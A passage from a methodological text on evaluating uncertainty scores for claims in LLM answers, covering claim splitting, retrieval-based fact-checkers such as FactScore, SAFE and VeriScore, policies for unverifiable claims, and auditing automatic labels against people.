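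Dropping unmatched claims favours token-probability methods, even though every method is then scored on the same list. An agreement method, or one that asks the model whether a claim is true, can score an unmatched claim. CCP can't, and the evaluation doesn't penalize it for that. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose CCP had to give the missing 5% random scores, and errors were as common among them as elsewhere. About 90% of pairs of one true and one false claim would contain no missing claim and keep their AUROC of 0.66, while the other 10% would average 0.5, giving 0.64 overall. Asking the model whether the claim is true scored 0.61. If that method did equally well on the missing claims, CCP's lead would shrink from 0.05 to about 0.03, and a drop of that size could erase a lead of 0.01 or 0.02.

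The dropped claims matter less in comparisons between token-probability methods, because these methods all lack the same words. However, the dropped claims are probably the most heavily reworded ones, and nobody has reported whether they contain more errors than the rest.

An evaluator can recover some of these claims. *BALTO* (2026), which trains models to make fewer factual errors, has a similar problem locating a wrong phrase among the generated tokens. It searches for the exact text first, then ignores differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. If it can't isolate the wrong part reliably, it uses the whole claim. An evaluator could similarly fall back on all the words of the source sentence. Methods that multiply probabilities give higher uncertainty scores when more words are included, so it helps to report results both with and without the recovered claims.

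### Fixing one division for every method

Researchers comparing uncertainty methods should divide the answers into claims once, before computing any scores, and use the same claims and labels for every method. Otherwise a method can score better just because its splitter produced easier claims. They should publish the list of claims, the splitting prompt, the exact model version and the number of unmatched claims for each model. Wanner and colleagues also recommend removing claims that the original sentence doesn't support. This safeguard removes few claims, only 1.2 of 43.5 per biography in their finest division.

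Standalone claims are the better choice if the comparison includes agreement methods or a fact-checker that isn't given the full answer. The fixed rule suits a test of token-probability methods meant to run while the model is writing. If neither fits the compute budget, answers can be divided into ordinary sentences. Bouchard and colleagues, who split answers into sentences with standard software instead of a language model, recommend checking each sentence against extra answers as a competitive baseline that takes little compute.

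Using the same claims for every method makes the comparison consistent, but it can still favor some methods. Suppose a model gives every word a probability of 0.95. If the uncertainty score is one minus the product of these probabilities, a two-word claim scores 0.10 and a six-word claim scores 0.26. Longer claims also have more details that can be wrong, so a method that multiplies probabilities does better partly because its scores rise with length, an advantage that a method averaging over words doesn't have. The advantage seems small in Fadeeva and colleagues' data, where CCP scored 0.66 with multiplication and 0.65 with a version adjusted for length, but it could be larger where claims vary more in length.

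Similar scores under different ways of dividing answers are weak evidence that a method behaves the same under both. Dentan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.772 for CCP on their pieces, close to the 0.74 reported elsewhere for rewritten claims, and take this as a sign that their adaptation preserved the method's behaviour. But the two evaluations also used different questions, models and labels, and the effects of these differences could have offset one another.

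Checking whether a ranking depends on claim size may not require new labels. If the claims are small and don't overlap, an evaluator can merge the claims in each sentence, label the sentence incorrect if any of them is incorrect, and recompute every uncertainty score for the whole sentence. Going from sentences to smaller claims is harder, because an "incorrect" label on a sentence doesn't show which part is wrong.

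## Labelling claims with a retrieval-based fact-checker

After fixing the list of claims, an evaluator needs a correctness label for each one. A retrieval-based fact-checker retrieves text relevant to the claim, and a language model then judges whether that text supports it. Either step can produce a wrong label. For example, in the test by Fadeeva and colleagues, a biography generated by Vicuna 13b claims that "Ray Charles incorporated elements of Latin music into his sound." FactScore marked this as unsupported, but the human annotators marked it as true, since Wikipedia describes Charles's hit "What'd I Say" as a mixture of styles that included Latin music.

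### FactScore: passages from a stored article

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a source that readers trust supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. For biographies, the source is English Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the assumptions behind this method: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim counts equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself.

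The Ray Charles claim goes through these steps:

1. FactScore takes the stored Wikipedia article on Ray Charles, divided into passages.
2. A retrieval model compares the claim with the passages and picks those closest to it in meaning.
3. The program writes a prompt made of the chosen passages, the claim and the question "True or False?"
4. A language model answers. If the program has access to the model's probabilities, it checks whether "True" or "False" is more likely. Otherwise, as with ChatGPT, it looks for one of the two words in the reply.
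5. The program records the claim as supported or not supported.

The model is given only the retrieved passages, which may not have included the sentence about "What'd I Say". Or it may have had the sentence but failed to connect one song to the singer's sound in general. Fadeeva and colleagues suspect that both kinds of failure occur, and that the model sometimes answers wrongly even when it has the right information. Without a record of the retrieved passages, nobody can tell which happened here.

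"Labelled with FactScore" can mean several things, because Min and colleagues built more than one version. Fadeeva and colleagues used the one described above, with ChatGPT as the judge. It errs mostly by accepting unsupported claims. A stricter version accepts a claim only if it also passes a second test. This test hides each token of the claim in turn, estimates that token's likelihood given the reference text, and rejects the claim if the average likelihood is too low.

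Min and colleagues recommend running two versions of the fact-checker and reporting how well their scores correlate. Across biographies from 13 sources, 12 of them language models, the average scores from their two best versions had a correlation of 0.99. This is more reassuring for ranking language models by accuracy than for testing uncertainty scores, because labelling errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, whereas AUROC uses each label separately. An evaluator who runs both versions should therefore also count the claims that the two versions label differently.

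The automatic version also has fewer labels than the human annotation it imitates. Min and colleagues' annotators marked about 10% to 16% of claims, depending on the model, as irrelevant to the question. Many of these claims depended on an earlier statement that turned out to be unsupported. If a biography invents a film and then describes its plot, for instance, the plot is neither right nor wrong about the person. A program that accepts only "True" or "False" has to give such claims one of those two labels. The published human scores effectively count them as errors. ChatGPT's 58.3%, for example, is its supported claims divided by all its claims, including irrelevant ones.

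### SAFE and VeriScore: evidence from web search

FactScore needs a reference article, which many questions don't have. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues released in 2024 with the LongFact prompts, uses Google Search instead. A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own and decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. The model then writes a search query, reads the results and can search again before giving a verdict. For the Ray Charles claim, a first query about Latin music might return only general biographies, and a second about "What'd I Say" might find the description of the song.

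Repeated searching gives the fact-checker more chances to find evidence, but it makes the labels harder to reproduce because each new query depends on the results of the previous one. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object to the preparatory steps as well, because they found that the relevance check discarded some verifiable claims.

Their own system, VeriScore, searches once per claim. Unlike the other two, it extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. The Ray Charles claim would qualify. VeriScore sends the text of the claim to Google through a paid service called Serper and keeps the title, link and snippet (the short extract shown on a search page) of up to ten results. A language model then uses this list to label the claim.

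Song and colleagues started with three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the results support every part of the claim, and none contradicts it.
- **Contradicted:** at least one result contradicts at least one part.
- **Inconclusive:** the results leave some part of the claim unsettled, or they disagree with each other about it.

When people applied these definitions to 320 claims, they found only nine that the search results contradicted. Song and colleagues therefore merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, "unsupported". They also tried having language models choose among all three verdicts, but the models did worse than when choosing between two.

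The first search result helped support or refute a claim in 35.6% of cases, and the tenth in only 13.3%. Using only the first five results would save some reading but lose some evidence, since the sixth to ninth were still useful more than a quarter of the time.

Snippets work best for claims that resemble sentences in an encyclopedia. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which VeriScore had marked as unsupported. They found no direct evidence against any of the unsupported claims. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers. Another was that a manoeuvre in the Philippines was flawless because of the commander's strategic skill, a judgment that would take many documents to support. An "unsupported" label on such a claim is weak evidence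 that the model made it up.

| | FactScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | all | those a model considers relevant | those a model considers verifiable |
| Source | stored copy of Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Search method | compares the claim with passages | a model writes queries, several if needed | the claim itself is the query |
| Judge reads | the closest passages | results of all searches | up to ten titles, links and snippets |
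| Final verdicts | supported, not supported | supported, not supported, irrelevant | supported, unsupported |

### What a label costs

Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography. Each biography had 26 to 41 claims, so this comes to 10 to 15 cents per claim.

Automatic labelling isn't necessarily much cheaper than paying people. Song and colleagues spent $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, prompting commercial models to evaluate 400 of GPT-4o's answers. They don't give a price per claim, but typical answers to most of their prompts had between 11 and 32 claims. At 20 claims per answer, extracting and labelling each claim would cost about 13 cents. This is close to what Min and colleagues paid people, although the two studies used different texts. At 13 cents per claim, labelling a set as large as Bouchard and colleagues' 112,000 claims would cost nearly $15,000.

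Song and colleagues priced only SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps. The fixed wording of those two prompts costs 1.7 cents per claim on GPT-4, excluding the claim itself and any searches. Processing 100 claims one after another takes 35 minutes.

These are 2024 prices, and running an open model avoids most of the cost. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on GPT-4o's verdicts, and it checks about 10,000 claims in two hours. The search service still charges for each query. An evaluator who plans to relabel the claims, for example with a stronger model, can save the search results to avoid paying for them twice.

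### How uncertainty evaluations use these designs

Uncertainty researchers usually reuse an existing fact-checker, but they often change its source, its judge or both. Fadeeva and colleagues changed little when labelling their English claims.

FactScore supports only English, so Fadeeva and colleagues had people label 1,603 claims in Chinese, 386 in Arabic and 146 in Russian. Two annotators checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article, and the claim was labelled incorrect unless both agreed that it was supported. Because the English labels come from FactScore and the others from people, differences in AUROC between English and the other languages may partly reflect the labelling method.

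Vashurin and colleagues removed the manual work in their benchmark, LM-Polygraph, by using GPT-4 to label claims from biographies in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. They prompted GPT-4 in the relevant language to reason step by step and then choose "supported", "unsupported" or "unknown". They extracted 10,437 claims in total and discarded those labelled "unknown", which made up no more than 8% for any model or language.

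GPT-4 seems to have judged the claims from memory, without retrieval. The word "supported" suggests a comparison with a text, but the paper describes no search, no stored articles and no evidence in the prompt. Min and colleagues tested a similar setup with ChatGPT. Without passages, it marked 82% of InstructGPT's claims as supported, while human annotators marked 43%. GPT-4 is a stronger model, and LM-Polygraph's questions are about some of the most famous people of the past century, so its labels are probably much more accurate than ChatGPT's, though the method is still a poor choice for obscure subjects.

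A fact-checker that judges claims from memory can also repeat the tested model's errors, because language models learn from much of the same text. If the tested model confidently repeats a popular myth about Einstein and GPT-4 labels it correct, the evaluation rewards the uncertainty method for giving a false claim a low uncertainty score. A fact-checker that compares the claim with a good article on Einstein may catch the error.

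The two papers' Russian results are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4 marked 58.6% of the Russian claims as unsupported, compared with 17% to 21% in the other languages. The Russian text came from Vikhr 7B, a Russian model. Fadeeva and colleagues had also tested this model, and their annotators marked only 27.4% of its claims as unsupported, despite the strict rule. The two papers may have used different lists of people, and the earlier sample was small, but with a gap this wide, the Russian labels need checking before anyone relies on the AUROC values based on them.

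The choice of source also affects comparisons between papers. Bouchard and colleagues graded claims against Wikipedia alone, while Zhang and colleagues also used Google Search, so "incorrect" means something slightly different in each set of results.

### Current versions

The 2023 and 2024 designs are still in use, with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, runs VeriScore with GPT-5. VeriScore still sends each claim to a search engine as a query, but GPT-5 is several generations newer than the GPT-4 and GPT-4o that Song and colleagues used. A stronger model may connect separate pieces of evidence better, but it still can't use a sentence that the search snippets leave out.

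A new model can also label claims using what it learned in training. A recent model's training data probably covered Ray Charles and Latin music, so it may mark the claim as supported even when the snippets contain nothing about it. That would correct this label, but the label would no longer depend only on the retrieved evidence. Anyone upgrading the judge can test for this by pairing well-known true claims with unrelated search results and checking whether the judge marks them as supported.

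Papers compute even the overall VeriScore in different ways. The score combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with a measure of quantity, which reaches its maximum when the answer has at least *K* supported claims. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that models make on a type of question, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 15 of them supported. With the same labels, its overall score is 0.67 if *K* is 25 and 0.75 if *K* is 20. An uncertainty evaluation uses only the labels, so *K* doesn't affect it, but researchers can't use published overall scores as evidence that two papers' labels agree.

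Some newer systems are designed to be faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is trained on answers whose claims VeriScore has already extracted and labelled, so it can reproduce VeriScore's mistakes. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

Others change how the evidence is collected. FaStFact gives the judge text from whole web pages instead of snippets, and EAVer, from September 2026, uses a search agent trained for the task. Reading whole pages could help with claims like the one about stuffed tigers, where the missing link may be a few paragraphs away from the words that matched the query, but the judge then has much more text to read per claim.

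### Stored Wikipedia or live search

**Coverage.** A stored article contains only some of the true facts about a person. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, all from PerplexityAI, a system that writes answers from search results. In seven cases, the annotators had chosen that label because Wikipedia didn't mention the claim. One of these claims named a film that the actress Julia Faye had really appeared in but that was missing from her page. Three more labels were wrong, typically because the subject's own article didn't mention the fact. For example, Wikipedia's article on *Românul* confirms that the activist Zamfir Arbore was on its staff, but the article on Arbore doesn't. Searching all of Wikipedia instead of one article would fix errors like this one and keep the advantages of a stored copy.

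Such gaps probably affect obscure people most, because their articles tend to be short. The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least, and facts missing from the articles may explain a small part of that drop.

Web search reaches far more text, including news and specialist sites, but the fact-checker reads very little of it. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, drawn from many kinds of questions, the search results fully supported only 55%. Many of the other claims may well have supporting evidence on the web that wasn't in the ten snippets the fact-checker read.

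Labels are easier to reproduce when the fact-checker searches a stored copy of its sources rather than the live web. Web pages change or disappear, and search engines change how they rank them, so rerunning a live search can give the same claim a different label even with the same judge.

Saving the search results solves most of this. For 10,000 claims, VeriScore collects at most 100,000 results, each with a title, link and snippet, which fit easily on a laptop. Later researchers can give the saved evidence to another judge and see how many labels change. But they can't check whether a snippet misrepresents its page unless someone also saved the page.

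Because facts change, a claim's label can depend on the date of the evidence used to check it. Suppose a model writes in a biography that a politician is a government minister, and she resigns a month later. A live search the following year would probably label the claim "unsupported", even though it was true when the model made it. A copy of Wikipedia from the month of writing would give the right label. An older copy can lead the fact-checker to mark true claims about recent events as unsupported. This matters more as models improve, because a new model may know about events more recent than a widely used copy. Evaluators should therefore save a fresh copy when they generate the answers, rather than reuse the one that comes with the fact-checker's code.

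An old copy of the sources is unsuitable for checking answers to some questions. Song and colleagues had models continue passages from books published in 2023 and 2024, and they included questions whose answers change quickly. Live search is the natural choice for such questions, provided the fact-checker searches soon after the models answer.

Wikipedia contains errors, and a language model may repeat them. For example, PerplexityAI generated the claim that Sajid Nadiadwala won several debut-director awards for the film *Kick*. The same claim appears in the text of a Wikipedia article, but a table in Wikipedia lists only one award, and Min and colleagues found that the table was correct. The human annotators marked the claim as unsupported, but an automatic fact-checker would probably have accepted it if the retrieval model had picked the text instead of the table.

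The web has more such errors and fewer editors to correct them. VeriScore offers some protection because it doesn't count a claim as supported if any search result contradicts it. But results disagreed for only seven of the 320 claims. Most of the retrieved pages may have been reliable, or searches may often have returned wrong pages without a correct one to contradict them.

Pages written by language models are a particular risk for a fact-checker that uses the claim itself as its query, because such a query favours pages that state the claim in similar words. If a model has invented a prize for a minor novelist and someone has published the text, the search may return that page first, and the judge may accept it as support and label the false claim "correct". This is most likely for errors that models make often, which are also the errors they tend to be most confident about. An evaluator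 can reduce the risk by excluding pages that first appeared after language models came into wide use, but this also removes the evidence for recent events. A less drastic option is to restrict searches to a list of trusted sites.

The fact-checker can also label a false claim as true when the tested model searches the web itself, as PerplexityAI does, because both may retrieve the same incorrect page. A stored source that the model didn't use gives a more independent check.

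For biographies and other subjects that Wikipedia covers well, a recent copy of Wikipedia is usually the better choice, as long as the fact-checker can search all of it. For open-ended questions, the best compromise is to search the web once, soon after generating the answers, and treat the saved results as a fixed source.

### What a paper must report

The name of a fact-checker isn't enough to reproduce its labels. Each of the settings below can change a verdict.

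| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | the exact wording sent to the fact-checker, and whether it also received the question or the full answer |
| Source | the language and date of the Wikipedia copy, or the search service and the dates of the searches |
| Scope | the subject's article only, all of Wikipedia, or the web, with any excluded sites |
| Query | the claim itself or a query written by a model, and the maximum number of searches |
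| Evidence | the retrieval model and the number and length of passages, or the number of search results and whether the judge read snippets or whole pages |
| Judge | the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before answering |
| Reading the reply | a comparison of probabilities or a search for a word, and the rule for replies that contain neither verdict |
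| Verdicts | all the options the judge had, which of them the researchers merged, and how many claims they discarded |

A paper that labels claims without retrieved evidence should say so, since readers will otherwise assume from a word like "supported" that the judge had a source.

Settings alone may not be enough if the judge is a commercial model, because the company can change or withdraw it. Publishing the retrieved evidence and the judge's full reply for every claim lets others inspect the labels after that happens. It also helps to run the whole fact-checker twice on a few hundred claims, with new searches the second time, and report how many labels change. If 5% of the labels change, a difference of 0.01 in AUROC between two uncertainty methods may not be reproducible.

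## Deciding what to do with unverifiable claims

A claim that a fact-checker marks as "not supported" may still be true, or may be a statement that nobody could call true or false. This verdict can cover four cases. The first two examples below come from Min and colleagues, and the others from Song and colleagues.

| Case | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted claim | The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023. | Wikipedia gives November 2020. |
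| True fact missing from the source | The actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). | Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it. |
| Claim that no public source settles | "My grandpa assembled a TV." | Nobody has published anything about it. |
| Opinion or vague statement | "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape." "All My Sons has key themes." | No evidence could contradict either statement. |

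The last three cases are all unverifiable, meaning that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. A fact-checker therefore cannot tell them apart, although only some of them could be errors.

Sometimes only a minority of the claims judged "not supported" are refuted. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, and only 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Five were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia, and most of the rest were either missing from the page or mislabeled by the annotators.

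Refuted claims can be far rarer than unverifiable ones. *LLMpedia* (2026) had a language model write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims in them. For GPT-5-mini, 68.4% of claims were true, 30.5% were unverifiable and only 1.2% were false. The error rate is under 2% if the unverifiable claims are excluded and almost 32% if they are counted as incorrect.

A fact-checker can label a claim "refuted" when the relevant fact is only missing from its sources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reviewed 606 cases in which a fact-checker had rejected a claim about heart treatment. The audit sorted them into real errors, mistakes by the fact-checker, facts outside its collection of guidelines, and mismatches between editions of a guideline. A clinical expert then checked 62 entries provisionally classed as real errors and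 decided that three were facts missing from the collection.

### How much a narrow source leaves out

A fact-checker that consults fewer texts finds support for fewer true claims. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using models that received three Wikipedia passages with each question. They labelled whether the passages supported each claim and, separately, whether it was true according to any reliable source. The passages supported 37.3% of Llama 3B's claims, but 91.0% of all its claims were true.

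The gap is unusually wide because the prompt asked the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. All of Wikipedia is a much better source than three passages, but it has the same limitation. In *LLMpedia*, 43% of the subjects were outside Wikipedia. Selected web pages confirmed 57.6% of the claims about those subjects, but a fact-checker restricted to Wikipedia would have marked most of these confirmed claims as unsupported.

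The choice of label can reverse the ranking of uncertainty methods. Fadeeva and colleagues report a prediction rejection ratio, which is high when discarding the most uncertain claims removes most of the incorrect ones. A ratio of zero means the method does no better than discarding claims at random. The table gives the results for two methods on Llama 3B's answers.

| Method | Incorrect means false | Incorrect means not in the three passages |
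|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.207 | −0.242 |
| Perplexity | −0.081 | 0.315 |

A model usually gives high probabilities to words it copies from its prompt, so perplexity probably separates copied claims from the rest, whether or not they are true. Perplexity looks like the better method when the label is "not in the passages", but it does slightly worse than chance when the label is truth. A label based on all of Wikipedia would probably distort the comparison less.

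### Drop them, count them, or keep them apart

**Dropping unverifiable claims** limits the test to claims whose labels are based on evidence. The best reason to do this is that a method shouldn't lose points for assigning low uncertainty to a true fact that Wikipedia omits.

But dropping unverifiable claims also removes many invented ones. If a model makes up a prize for a minor novelist, a search is unlikely to find a page saying that the prize doesn't exist. Search results contradicted only nine of Song and colleagues' 320 claims but were inconclusive for 135, so dropping the inconclusive ones would remove most of the claims that could be fabrications.

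**Counting them as incorrect** keeps these fabrications in the test and suits readers who want to know which claims have evidence. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, adopts this policy and uses only Wikipedia as evidence, as an approximation of the models' training data. On this view, the model had no known basis for making a claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. But models also learn from much text outside Wikipedia, so this reasoning is weak for subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly.

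The argument is stronger for complete reference pages. A detailed article on an actress would normally list her films, so a missing film is some evidence that she wasn't in it. For this reason, Min and colleagues classed claims about unlisted films as contradicted by the whole page. The Julia Faye claim shows that this inference can fail, but it's more reasonable for major films than for details such as donations to charity.

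Counting unverifiable claims as inaccurate makes little sense for opinions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate sentences from a chatbot's answers as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not requiring attribution. They then counted everything except "accurate" as inaccurate, so a sentence that makes no factual claim could count as a factual error.

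**Keeping a third class** preserves the distinction, so readers can apply whichever policy suits their purpose. It also makes labelling harder, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. The annotator guide in *VeriTrail* (2025) has a workable rule for this. If the evidence is relevant but may be too weak, annotators choose the verdict they lean towards and mark it as uncertain. They use a separate label for conflicting evidence only when the claim seems about equally likely to be supported or refuted.

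*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a labelling prompt with the opposite default to *HalluLens*. Under this prompt, the judge labels an answer a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or itself, or gets a specific detail wrong. Vague answers and details missing from the reference don't count as hallucinations. This avoids penalizing true details that the reference leaves out, but an invented detail can also be accepted if the judge doesn't recognize it as false.

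### What four common label sources do

Published evaluations often combine these policies, removing some unverifiable claims before the fact-check and counting others as incorrect afterwards.

| Label source | Opinions and vague statements | Factual claims with no evidence either way |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | incorrect if the source doesn't support them | incorrect |
| SAFE | dropped if judged irrelevant, otherwise incorrect if unsupported | incorrect |
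| VeriScore | left out when extracting claims | incorrect |
| Fadeeva and colleagues' 2025 dataset | dropped | dropped |

The labels that Bouchard and colleagues used follow the same policy as VeriScore's, because the team excluded subjective claims.

SAFE's relevance check is a poor way to remove unverifiable claims. Song and colleagues applied it to five texts containing 211 claims. It removed about 23 of them (11%), but 58% of those were relevant. One of these was the claim that Castello Maniace, a castle in Sicily, was built from 1232 to 1239. The question was about beautifully decorated castles, and this castle was an example in the answer. Most of the other removed claims weren't worth checking, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace".

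Skipping the relevance check can also raise scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored long answers with VeriScore, which credits supported claims even if they don't answer the question. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points. Relevance and verifiability are separate questions, so an evaluator who filters for both should report how many claims each filter removes.

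VeriScore's extraction step also removes different amounts of text depending on the question. It extracted about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, 0.9 from its answers to ordinary chatbot requests and 0.03 from its stories. How a test treats opinions therefore matters little if it is based on biographies but a lot if it is based on everyday conversations.

### An example where the policy changes the winner

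Suppose a fact-checker labels 100 claims and finds 70 supported, 10 refuted and 20 unverifiable. Method 1 is better at giving refuted claims higher uncertainty than supported ones, while Method 2 is better at giving unverifiable claims higher uncertainty than supported ones.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted claim ranked above supported claim | 85% of pairs | 80% of pairs |
| Unverifiable claim ranked above supported claim | 60% of pairs | 75% of pairs |
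| AUROC with unverifiable claims dropped | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| AUROC with unverifiable claims counted as incorrect | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Dropping the unverifiable claims leaves 10 × 70 = 700 pairs. Method 1 orders 595 of them correctly, compared with 560 for method 2, so method 1 does better.

Counting the 20 unverifiable claims as incorrect adds 20 × 70 = 1,400 pairs, for a total of 2,100. Method 1 now orders 595 + 840 = 1,435 pairs correctly, and method 2 orders 560 + 1,050 = 1,610 correctly. Method 2 is now well ahead, although no uncertainty score has changed.

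With *R* refuted and *U* unverifiable claims, the AUROC under the second policy is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R \times A_R + U \times A_U}{R + U}$$

Here *A*ᴿ is the AUROC for refuted against supported claims, and *A*ᵁ is the AUROC for unverifiable against supported claims. Method 1 leads by 0.05 on the refuted claims and trails by 0.15 on the unverifiable ones, so the two methods tie when there are three times as many refuted claims as unverifiable ones. With 10 refuted claims, method 1 is ahead if there are three unverifiable claims and behind if there are four.

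Unverifiable claims can have much more weight in real data. In Song and colleagues' sample, they make up 135 of the 144 unsupported claims, or 94%. An AUROC computed on that sample with the merged "unsupported" label would mainly measure how well a method separates supported claims from unverifiable ones, and the method's ability to find refuted claims would hardly affect the result.

The policy also changes the share of incorrect claims. In the example, the share is 12.5% (10 of 80) if the evaluator drops the unverifiable claims and 30% (30 of 100) if the evaluator counts them as incorrect. If all 20 unverifiable claims are either true or false, the actual share of incorrect claims among the 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Using 12.5% as an estimate for all 100 assumes that unverifiable claims are false no more often than the rest, which is doubtful if many are fabrications.

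### Errors left when people review only some verdicts

Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) dropped claims that remained unverifiable after checks by a model and by students. Their dataset contains answers to 76 questions. They chose 44 from an existing collection because models had made the most unsupported claims on them. GPT-4 wrote the other 32, which were technical questions such as how solar power generates electricity. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim as true, false or unverifiable. Students then reviewed every claim labelled false or unverifiable and corrected the label where necessary.

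Reviewing these claims was a sensible use of the students' time, because in random samples about 90% of the "true" labels were right, compared with about 40% of the "false" and "unverifiable" ones. The students reviewed 359 of the 1,782 claims in Llama 3B's answers. Judging from the final shares, they changed about 200 of those 359 to "true". On a sample of 100 claims, the review raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%.

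However, nobody reviewed the other 1,423 claims, which GPT-4o had labelled true. If 10% of those labels are wrong, about 142 false or unverifiable claims remain in the dataset marked as correct. If three-quarters of those are false, the dataset has about 107 false claims marked correct, compared with about 103 marked incorrect. These estimates are rough because they rest on small samples, but most of the remaining errors are claims wrongly marked correct.

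The false claims that GPT-4o labeled "true" are probably also the more plausible errors, since it missed them even with a web search. A method that gives high uncertainty to such a claim loses points for a correct warning. If the tested model is also confident about these claims, the labels are wrong most often where uncertainty is low, which can distort comparisons between methods. Having the students also check a random 200 of the "true" labels would have increased their checking work by a little over half, and it would have shown what kinds of false claims GPT-4o missed.

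The unverifiable claims that GPT-4o labelled true also stay in the dataset as correct, while those it labelled unverifiable are dropped. The policy therefore removes only the unverifiable claims that the fact-checker flagged as suspicious.

The boundary between "false" and "unverifiable" matters too, because the evaluation counts false claims as incorrect but excludes unverifiable ones. The students were told to label claims unverifiable if they were ambiguous, subjective or underspecified, or if they lacked evidence. Some of these were probably ordinary claims that had lost their context when the text was split.

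In this dataset, 5.6% of Llama 8B's claims are unverifiable and 5.0% are false. Counting the unverifiable claims as incorrect would more than double the number of incorrect claims, which is enough to change a close ranking.

### Whether high uncertainty on these claims is a fault

Method 2 in the example does well under one policy because it gives many unverifiable claims a high uncertainty score. This may be a strength, because if the claims are about invented prizes and companies, the method has found errors that the fact-checker couldn't confirm.

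High uncertainty can be reasonable even for a true claim that the source omits. A model may have guessed that Julia Faye was in *Cleopatra* because she often worked with its director, Cecil B. DeMille. A good method should then give the claim a fairly high uncertainty score, because most guesses of this kind would be wrong. If the model had clear information about the film's cast, the same score would be a mistake. The claim's label is the same in both cases, but over many claims a method that recognizes guesses will do better.

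A model usually can't know whether a claim is true when no public source confirms or refutes it. If a chatbot writes that a named shopkeeper's grandfather once assembled a television, it has no basis for the claim unless the user supplied the information. High uncertainty is appropriate for such a claim, and very low uncertainty would be worrying.

Opinions are different because they contain no error to predict. An agreement method may give "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" a high uncertainty score because ten other answers use different comparisons. A product that deletes high-scoring claims would remove this harmless explanation of a plant pigment. Evaluators should exclude opinions from the AUROC. If the product will process whole answers, they should also report separately how often a method flags opinions.

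High uncertainty on an unverifiable factual claim isn't a fault in itself, and neither policy scores method 2 quite correctly. Dropping these claims gives it no credit for flagging possible fabrications, while counting them as incorrect gives it credit for every claim it flags, including true ones.

More searching would settle some of these cases, but perhaps not many. Song and colleagues searched by hand for better evidence on 15 inconclusive claims. A full web page confirmed that Google Angular, a tool for building web applications, supports a technique called dependency injection. A popular science article weakly contradicted a claim about chemical reactions in a battery. Two claims were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists finding Roman weapons "on a sweltering summer afternoon". The other 11 remained unresolved.

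### Reporting more than one policy

An evaluation should report the number of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims for each model. For each uncertainty method, it should also report two AUROCs, one for refuted against supported claims and one for unverifiable against supported claims. The first is the AUROC with unverifiable claims dropped, and readers can use the weighted average above to calculate the AUROC with those claims counted as incorrect.

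The evaluator should choose the main policy before seeing the methods' scores. Counting unverifiable factual claims as incorrect suits a product that shows readers which statements need a source. Dropping them is better for testing whether a method detects known falsehoods. If the two policies rank the methods differently, the evaluator should report that instead of naming a single winner.

Dropping unverifiable claims can require a much larger sample. At the rate Song and colleagues found, an evaluator would need to label about 3,200 claims to get 90 refuted ones.

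A fact-checker that outputs only "supported" and "not supported" can't provide these figures directly. Asking a language model to choose among three verdicts from the start may reduce accuracy, as Song and colleagues found. Evaluators can instead keep the two-way check and pass only the "not supported" claims to a second judge, which decides whether the saved evidence contradicts them. People should review a sample of the second judge's decisions, along with some claims that the first check marked as supported. The second step can also be applied to older datasets if their creators saved the evidence.

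## Checking the fact-checker against people

An audit measures how often the automatic labels are wrong. People label a sample of the same claims, and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the fact-checker's. Published audits often report accuracy, the share of claims on which the two verdicts match. Accuracy can be high even when many of the claims the fact-checker labels "incorrect" are correct.

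### Why 90% accuracy can be poor

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the fact-checker mislabels 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| False claims | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The labels are right for 900 of the 1,000 claims, an accuracy of 90%. A program that labelled every claim "correct" would be just as accurate. Half of the 180 claims labelled incorrect are true, so an uncertainty method loses points when it rightly gives those 90 claims low uncertainty scores.

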